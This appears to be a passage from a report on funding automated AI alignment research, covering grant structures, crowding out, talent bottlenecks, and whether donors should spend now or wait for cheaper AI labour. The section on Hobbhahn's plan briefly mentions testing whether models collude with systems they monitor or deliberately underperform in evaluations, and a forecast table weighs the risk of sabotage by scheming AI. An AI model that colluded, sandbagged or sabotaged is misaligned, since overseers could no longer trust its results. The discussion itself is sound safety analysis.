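| Recipients | about 60 projects | one organisation, with a small budget for regrants |
| Funders | governments, companies and philanthropists | Coefficient Giving |
| Computing power | optional for each project | a main expense, for both tokens and GPUs |
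| Researchers | teams around the world | one large team in Berkeley, with some remote staff |

Grants from the Alignment Project are typically £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced $7.5 million for the fund. If all £27 million went to 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, or about $600,000. Spending $160 million at that average would take more than 260 grants. Each would need a research leader with a good idea, and expert reviewers to assess it, whereas Coefficient Giving had to assess Resolution once.

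But a shortage of people had not limited the small grants. OpenAI's money went to projects that reviewers had already approved, so the fund had more good proposals than it could pay for. At that scale, extra money directly bought extra research. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the institute's own scientists also mentor applicants. A fund several times larger would need more of those scientists' time, and some of them have now left for Resolution.

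Many separate teams are also less likely to share the same mistaken assumption than the parts of a single organisation. Resolution prefers a single organisation because ideas move faster inside it. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have very few exchanges before it arrives. Both arguments seem right, but they conflict, because the closer contact that speeds up research also makes it more likely that everyone adopts the same theory.

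### Founders are still scarce

Resolution admits that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams partly limits spending in the field, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it will draw on the supply of senior researchers without training many new ones. It has said it worries about the effect on younger people.

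The terms of the grant support the same conclusion. Coefficient Giving tied part of the $52 million to hiring success, so it probably doubted that money was always enough to hire staff. Its largest AI safety grant went to people who were already running alignment research elsewhere. When such people change employers, the field gains only to the extent that they achieve more in the new job than in the old one.

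This is reasonable evidence that the talent bottleneck has moved rather than vanished. If agents write the code and try out the proofs, a group needs fewer people for that work, but it still needs people who can choose a direction and lead others. The evidence doesn't prove that AI labour moved the bottleneck, because founders may have been just as scarce five years ago, when less funding was available for them.

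Irving hopes that mathematicians and physicists can lead this work without years in alignment, which might ease the shortage. He thinks few people have looked for the right definitions, so strong theorists may find some quickly. Coefficient Giving has made a similar bet, with an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. Superalignment also recruited newcomers to alignment, in its case machine-learning researchers, but it didn't last long enough to show whether they would do well.

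### Would AI companies pay for it anyway?

Crowding out happens when one funder's spending leads another to spend less on the same thing. If a donor spends D and AI companies respond by cutting their own spending by a share c of that amount, the field gains only (1 − c)·D. If c is 0.8, a $100 million grant adds $20 million of research. The grant's overall effect then depends heavily on whether the companies spend the other $80 million on other safety work or on making models more capable.

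Even without such a cut, a donor's dollar can add little because companies have already spent so much on the same work. On the logarithmic curve from the first section, the marginal return is k/B. If two lines of research have the same k, but one has a budget of $10 million and the other $1 billion, the next dollar achieves a hundred times as much in the smaller one.

Irving uses this reasoning to persuade safety researchers to leave AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that these companies already have many of them, and that if one left, the company "would pick up the slack" to some degree. If he is right, the same should hold for a donor who pays for agents to raise scores on alignment benchmarks. Companies have a commercial reason to build models that don't lie to customers or fall for prompt injection, and they have the agents and chips to do that work themselves.

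A company's announcement is poor evidence for a high value of c, and actual spending is much better evidence. In July 2023, a philanthropist could have read OpenAI's announcement and concluded that nobody else needed to pay for automated alignment research, but the team was gone ten months later.

Outside money can also attract money from companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project, which a government institute set up. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about a fifth of the fund. Some of the companies' money might otherwise have gone to their internal safety research, but OpenAI presents its grant as an addition to its own work.

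### Work that companies neglect

Crowding out should be weakest in research that companies do little of. According to Irving, they do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. He says they have begun to express interest in theory but still aren't doing it. He was recruiting theorists when he said this, but OpenAI's position is similar. It says it has an advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that independent teams are essential for conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work.

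The gap could close quickly, though. OpenAI has already run an unreleased model on hundreds of math problems. If automated theory proves useful for alignment, a company could use a similar model on the same questions within weeks, with far more computing power than Resolution can afford. The donor would then have paid mainly for showing that the approach works and for the definitions that made it possible. That might still be a good purchase. Resolution plans to publish its research openly by default, and its founders would welcome a company taking one of its ideas and completing the research.

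Resolution also intends to use its independence to publish evidence that alignment is hard as readily as evidence of success. A company may be slow to publicize a proof that its own method fails. Irving points out that theorists traditionally prize such results, and that some of the most famous papers in complexity theory show why whole families of proof techniques cannot answer the field's central question. Resolution also argues that safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few ideas because urgent problems with current models draw researchers' attention.

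### The strongest models may not be for sale

Independence limits access to the best models. Resolution expects companies to keep some of these models from general release for long periods. Companies may refuse to share them with outsiders who lack good security, or a government may prevent them from sharing. This problem has already occurred on a small scale, when Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its use for frontier AI research.

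For a funder, this weakens the argument about flat prices. Outsiders may be able to buy any amount of AI labour at a steady price, but only from models older than the ones AI companies use internally. If better judgement is worth more than extra copies, a company's thousand agents could achieve more than an outsider's ten thousand. Superalignment was limited by how much compute it could get inside OpenAI, while outside groups may be limited by the quality of the models they can buy.

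Security is partly a fixed cost, which favours large organisations. If protecting a frontier model costs $5 million a year (another guess), that is about a tenth of Resolution's budget under the earlier assumptions, and about eight times the average Alignment Project grant. Small teams could in principle share a secure system. Resolution would like to share its tools with other groups, but says it doesn't yet know how to do so with the security that companies will demand.

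This hinders theoretical work less than work on commercial models. Theoretical work needs a model that is good at mathematics, but not access to the internals of one that a company is about to release. Some of the persona studies that interest Irving also used small, openly available models.

### More money on the way

Resolution expects an enormous inflow of donations from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and from Anthropic's shareholders once the company goes public. Coefficient Giving also plans for a new wave of funding, but says it doesn't know how much will arrive or when.

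Coefficient is acting on that expectation in other fields too. In November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explained that Coefficient was speeding up its global health giving partly because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years. The commitment doesn't pay for any AI safety research.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put the field's funding at roughly $1.8 billion for 2026. If another $1 billion a year arrived and nothing else changed, the marginal return would fall by about 36% on the logarithmic curve and by 20% on the square-root curve. It would fall further if the new donors competed for the same founders.

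So far, much of the growth has gone into larger grants to groups that already have leaders. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving has also launched Project Tailwind to find new founders, and thinks many of the best candidates work at frontier AI companies.

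Both the founders and much of the money would then come from those companies. Donors whose wealth is in OpenAI or Anthropic shares would lose money if research persuaded governments to halt the training of new models, even if those donors give generously and never interfere. Resolution wants to raise its next, much larger sum from a mixture of sources. If it hopes to publish such research freely, the proportion that comes from the companies' shareholders will matter.

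## Whether to spend now or wait for cheaper AI labour

Donors who expect AI labour to get cheaper or better have to decide when to spend as well as where. If a dollar will buy five times as much research next year, they have a reason to wait. But the later research may arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform, and by then many other donors may be funding the same work.

### The case for holding most of the money

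Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for waiting in Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. MacAskill and Davidson think a donor could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times her money by investing in anticipation of one. They also expect AI systems that can replace people to remove the hiring bottleneck, letting organisations grow much faster than they can today, so they think most philanthropic money should be spent during the explosion rather than before it. They describe this as early-stage research and think the case is much weaker for small donors.

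*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply by the grantmaker Manifund, reports that MacAskill estimated in an unpublished draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029 and hold the rest in reserve. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better. For a donor with $10 billion, 5% is $500 million, or about $150 million a year from August 2026. Manifund's range is $0.9–1.5 billion a year.

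MacAskill and Davidson, writing about philanthropy in general, argue that donors shouldn't treat the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline. This advice is reasonable for a cause such as biodefence, which people would still need afterwards. It fits alignment less well, because much of the research is useful only before a developer deploys the system it was meant to make safe.

### When a later dollar wins

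Let q be the chance that the money is still useful after a year's wait, and let g be the factor by which the amount of research it buys grows in that year. (In the earlier section on checking, g stood for a production cost.) If every unit of research is worth the same, waiting achieves more on average when q·g is greater than 1. With q = 0.3 and g = 5, q·g is 1.5, so waiting achieves 50% more on average, even though there is a 70% chance that the money will come too late.

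This changes once returns diminish. Suppose each year's research has its own returns curve, because each year's models bring new problems. On the logarithmic curve from the first section, the marginal return doesn't depend on the price of labour, so a fivefold price cut doesn't affect whether to spend now or wait. Only q and how much others will be spending still matter. The table gives the value of a dollar held for a year, relative to a dollar spent today, if q is 0.3 and labour becomes five times cheaper.

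| Returns to research | Others spend the same | Others spend 3.3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Square root | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Logarithmic | 0.30 | 0.09 |

On the square-root curve, waiting is better than spending now if q is above 45% and budgets stay the same. If others spend 3.3 times as much next year, matching the growth in the field's philanthropic funding between 2025 and 2026, q must be above 81%. On the logarithmic curve, waiting can be better only if others spend less next year than this year.

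Giving each year's research its own curve of diminishing returns favours spending now, but old and new findings may instead add to a single stock of knowledge. Suppose the field starts from nothing and buys one unit of research this year, then five units next year with the same budget. If next year's research comes in time, the stock reaches six units, and an extra dollar spent next year adds five times as much to it as an extra dollar spent this year. If next year's research comes too late, only this year's spending counts, and an extra dollar adds to a stock of one unit.

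On the logarithmic curve, when q is 0.3, a dollar spent now is worth 0.7 + 0.3/6 = 0.75 and a dollar held is worth 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25. These values swap when q is 0.9, and they are equal when q is 0.6. Cheaper labour lowers this break-even point, but never below 0.5, even if the labour is nearly free. So on this curve too, a donor who thinks her money will probably come too late should spend it now.

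*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes a threshold for safety research. If researchers have done enough by the time human-level AI arrives, everything works out, and otherwise humanity goes extinct. Saving lets donors pay for more research in total, while spending early helps if AI arrives soon. In this model, an extra dollar matters only if it might bring total research over the threshold, so donors also need some idea of how much research is enough.

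### Other donors hold the same shares

The growth in g can come from cheaper labour or from investments. Investment growth doesn't cancel out on the logarithmic curve, because it gives the donor more dollars. If her money grows tenfold while others spend the same, every value in the table is ten times higher.

Manifund's main objection is that other donors won't keep spending the same amount. Most donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares, and many have promised to give away money they can't yet withdraw. In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of that year's philanthropic funding. If she waits until her investment has grown tenfold, she has $10 billion to give, but the $100 billion a year that others were waiting to give has become $1 trillion. Her share falls from half to about 1%. On the logarithmic curve, her gift adds 0.69k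 today but only about 0.01k later, about one-seventieth as much.

The figure of $100 billion a year looks too high for AI safety alone. Informal estimates put the total money available for AI safety philanthropy at about $40 billion to $100 billion, mostly in Anthropic shares. If the field's yearly spending grew tenfold, as the donor's investment does, the two increases would cancel out and the comparison would depend only on q. With q at 0.3, spending now would still be about three times as good as waiting.

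Whether to spend now or wait also depends on what other donors do. If most of them follow MacAskill's advice, the field's budget stays small and a dollar given today achieves more. If most of them spend quickly, a reserve becomes more valuable.

Manifund's argument is weakest on how fast the field can use money well. One donor with $10 billion who followed its advice would each year add an amount equal to between half and four-fifths of the field's estimated $1.8 billion for 2026. Its suggestions for spending large sums at once include election campaigns, its own regranting programme and, apparently as a joke, buying a college. These don't show that alignment research could absorb the money. Manifund's better argument is that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to build trust, so grants made today create opportunities to give one to five years from now. MacAskill agrees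 that such grants will often look best.

### What is getting cheaper?

The price of AI labour can mean the price of a token, of a fixed level of ability, or of a finished piece of research. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen steeply in recent years, as small models can now do what only the largest could before. The price of a finished task does not necessarily fall too, because newer agents can use far more tokens on each task. For example, finished work got no cheaper at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

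Even if agents become cheaper to run, the total cost of research may fall only slightly. In the week-long experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents' work cost about $8,000 per model, and the GPUs would have cost about $48,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. If inference became ten times cheaper and GPU rental stayed the same, the total would fall from $56,000 to $48,800, so g would be only 1.15. When expert checking makes up most of the cost, g is smaller still. In the earlier example of a $1,244 result, free agents lowered the cost to $1,200, which makes g about 1.04. Even with linear returns, waiting would then be better only if the money were at least 96% likely to remain useful.

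Waiting for better agents is easier to justify than waiting for cheaper ones. Claude Opus 4.8 could not turn an open research question into an acceptable paper, so cheaper tokens would not have helped. A later model that could do so might make g very large for that kind of work. It could also raise the share of results that pass checking, which would save reviewers' time.

### Will AI labour be for sale?

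Money that a donor saves for an intelligence explosion is useful only if the donor can buy AI labour once the explosion begins. AI companies would then want the same chips for their own research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes safety research as competing with capability research and customer services for the same computing power. If that computing power is worth far more to a company in capability research, the price to outsiders could rise just when the donor wants to buy, or the company could stop selling its best models.

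OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% applied to the computing power it had secured by then, not to the AI labour it would have during an intelligence explosion. In an interview recorded in October 2025, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, Cotra discusses the companies' plan to redirect AI labour from speeding up AI research to making AI safe. None of them had made a quantitative commitment to redirect that labour, and competition could make it very hard to redirect any. A binding allocation would also be difficult to enforce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that outsiders can detect and measure computing power, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research.

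*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes a more hopeful scenario. If a cautious coalition of developers kept its lead until its AI systems were very productive, and then paused dangerous capability research at the right time, even a fairly small lead could allow a lot of alignment research. Chips would be plentiful during such a pause, and a donor's reserve could be valuable, but the coalition would already own the chips and the models, so it might not need her money. She could try to contract for computing power in advance, though that would commit part of the reserve now.

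### A decisive six to twelve months

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity. It holds that the main bottleneck is structural barriers rather than a lack of intelligence, so better models won't remove it by themselves. The paper therefore rejects an assumption behind much of the case for waiting, which is that the capability of AI systems limits alignment research, so productivity will rise alongside the risks from more advanced AI. It calls this the "big" version of the claim that developers can solve alignment by automating the research. Some researchers and forecasters conclude from this version that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

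If institutions and AI labour are complements, institutional capacity limits output, as human judgement did in the first section's formula. Six to twelve months is a short time to expand that capacity.

The argument depends on institutions being slow to build even with AI help. Defenders of waiting could dispute this, since AI systems might write procedures, train staff or manage whole projects. But *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists several tasks that cognitive labour would speed up very little. They include physical security, where a single improvement can take months or years, and organisational culture, which usually changes just as slowly. A safety method that needs large training runs also needs a company's agreement to provide the chips. Forethought describes a similar worry that MacAskill has about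 his own proposal, which is that people can learn to give on a large scale only by trying things in sequence, a process that no amount of cognitive labour could shorten.

Preparation could matter a great deal even if the burst happens. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a rough scenario from Ryan Greenblatt in which AI makes work 3 times faster for one year and 10 times faster for the next. That is 13 years of work at today's pace. Greenblatt supposes that integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might remove about half the benefit, leaving roughly six extra years, and he calls even this quite optimistic. If earlier spending reduced the loss from a half to a third, it would add more than two years of research. Money that arrived during the burst would be too late to prevent much of that loss.

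### Capabilities research may speed up first

One forecast from January 2026 gives another reason for doubting a late rescue. It predicts that AI will make most kinds of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most safety research. The forecaster scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI should speed up more easily. The scores mix the forecaster's own judgements with ratings from three AI chatbots. Averaging them over the five areas gives:

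| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
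| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Some areas don't fit this pattern. Research on better algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, scores only 5.37 because it needs so much computing power. Interpretability, the study of models' internals, scores 5.53, and tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93. Alignment theory has the lowest score, at 4.04.

A gap of 1.24 points between these scores could correspond to a delay of one month or several years. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise, chose the weights by judgement and reports high uncertainty. The model also ignores how far researchers can split work into parallel parts and where people would slow it down. A sudden general advance in AI could speed up every area at almost the same time, which would make the order much less important.

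The result depends heavily on feedback. Without that factor, the averages would be 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. If safety research had feedback as clear as capabilities research has, its average would rise to about 6.4. On this model, better ways of measuring safety would nearly close the gap, which supports funding them early. However, nobody knows how to develop them for alignment theory, which scores only 1.4 on feedback.

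### Hobbhahn's plan to start now

Hobbhahn wants safety researchers to automate what they can with today's models and to prepare for the rest. He separates pipeline automation, where AI systems carry out procedures people have designed, from research automation, where they also come up with the ideas. In April 2025 he thought many safety pipelines were already feasible, but he was much more sceptical about research automation.

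One of his examples is a pipeline for monitoring. Before a new model arrives, a team prepares tests of whether the model would collude with an AI system it is supposed to watch or deliberately perform badly in evaluations. The team also sets up procedures for automated attacks on its own defences. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests, plugs the model into the procedures and gets better results immediately. A donor who pays for such a pipeline doesn't have to hold cash to gain from future progress, because each better model makes the pipeline more useful.

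Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to overtake almost all of this preparatory work. He wants a head start of a few months or years, long enough for each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. How early to start depends on how long the preparation takes, and one commenter on his post thought setting up the infrastructure could take more than two years.

In a later post, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he proposes to pay in stages:

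1. A team gets about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing. It has to show that spending more on its pipeline produces more safety, on a measure that it and the funder have agreed.
2. If it succeeds, it gets about $14 million to extend the result to larger budgets.
3. If the returns hold up, it gets about $108 million, of which $100 million goes on running the pipeline.

The final stage could begin only a few months after the second. If a third of teams pass the first stage and half of those pass the second, the expected cost per team is about $28 million, compared with $127 million if the funder committed everything at the start. Nearly two-thirds of the expected spending comes in the last stage. A funder who follows Hobbhahn therefore holds back most of the money, as MacAskill advises, but spends some now to find out where the rest should go.

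The agreed measure is the weak point, because teams may end up raising a number without making anything safer. Hobbhahn accepts this and says funders should stop a programme when it happens. The chart of spending against safety could also mislead an honest team. His earlier post sketches a final test in which spending doubles at each step, up to $200,000. If returns are logarithmic, a chart with a logarithmic spending axis shows them as a straight line, which can look reassuring. Yet the step from $100,000 to $200,000 adds only as much safety as the step from about $6,000 to $12,500, and costs 16 times as much.

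He also has a stake in the idea, since he considers monitoring one of the most obvious candidates for these grants and Apollo works on monitoring. He would like the field to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year over the next two to three years, a range too wide to give a funder much guidance on the total.

### Purchases that can't wait

Trained reviewers are the clearest example of something funders may need to pay for early. If a junior researcher needs two years with a mentor to learn to judge alignment work, and the decisive period lasts one year, a funder who waits until that period begins won't get any new reviewers in time, however much they spend. *We need unhobbled donors* argues more broadly that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, partly because fieldbuilding programmes can recruit able young people who are choosing a career now.

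Benchmarks and research environments also have to be built before agents can use them, but they lose value over time. Chen and colleagues note that people must adapt benchmarks to each model, because the same tasks are easier for more capable models. If a set of benchmarks lost half its usefulness every year, a set finished three years before it was needed would have only an eighth of its usefulness left. A large stockpile would therefore be a poor investment. Funders can instead support a team that keeps making new tests, since the team's skill should stay useful longer than any one benchmark.

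Large runs on problems that already have a good metric are the easiest to postpone, because an agent can start them within hours, they need little new staff, and a better model may get much further for the same money. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* likewise suggests postponing some projects that are mostly research engineering until agents can carry out a detailed plan.

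Suppose such a project would take people twelve months, and an agent that works four times as fast arrives after six. A team that waits for the agent finishes after nine months. A team that starts today does half the work before the agent arrives and the rest in six weeks, so it finishes after seven and a half months. Waiting therefore delays the result by six weeks but frees the team for half a year, which it could use to train reviewers or build tests.
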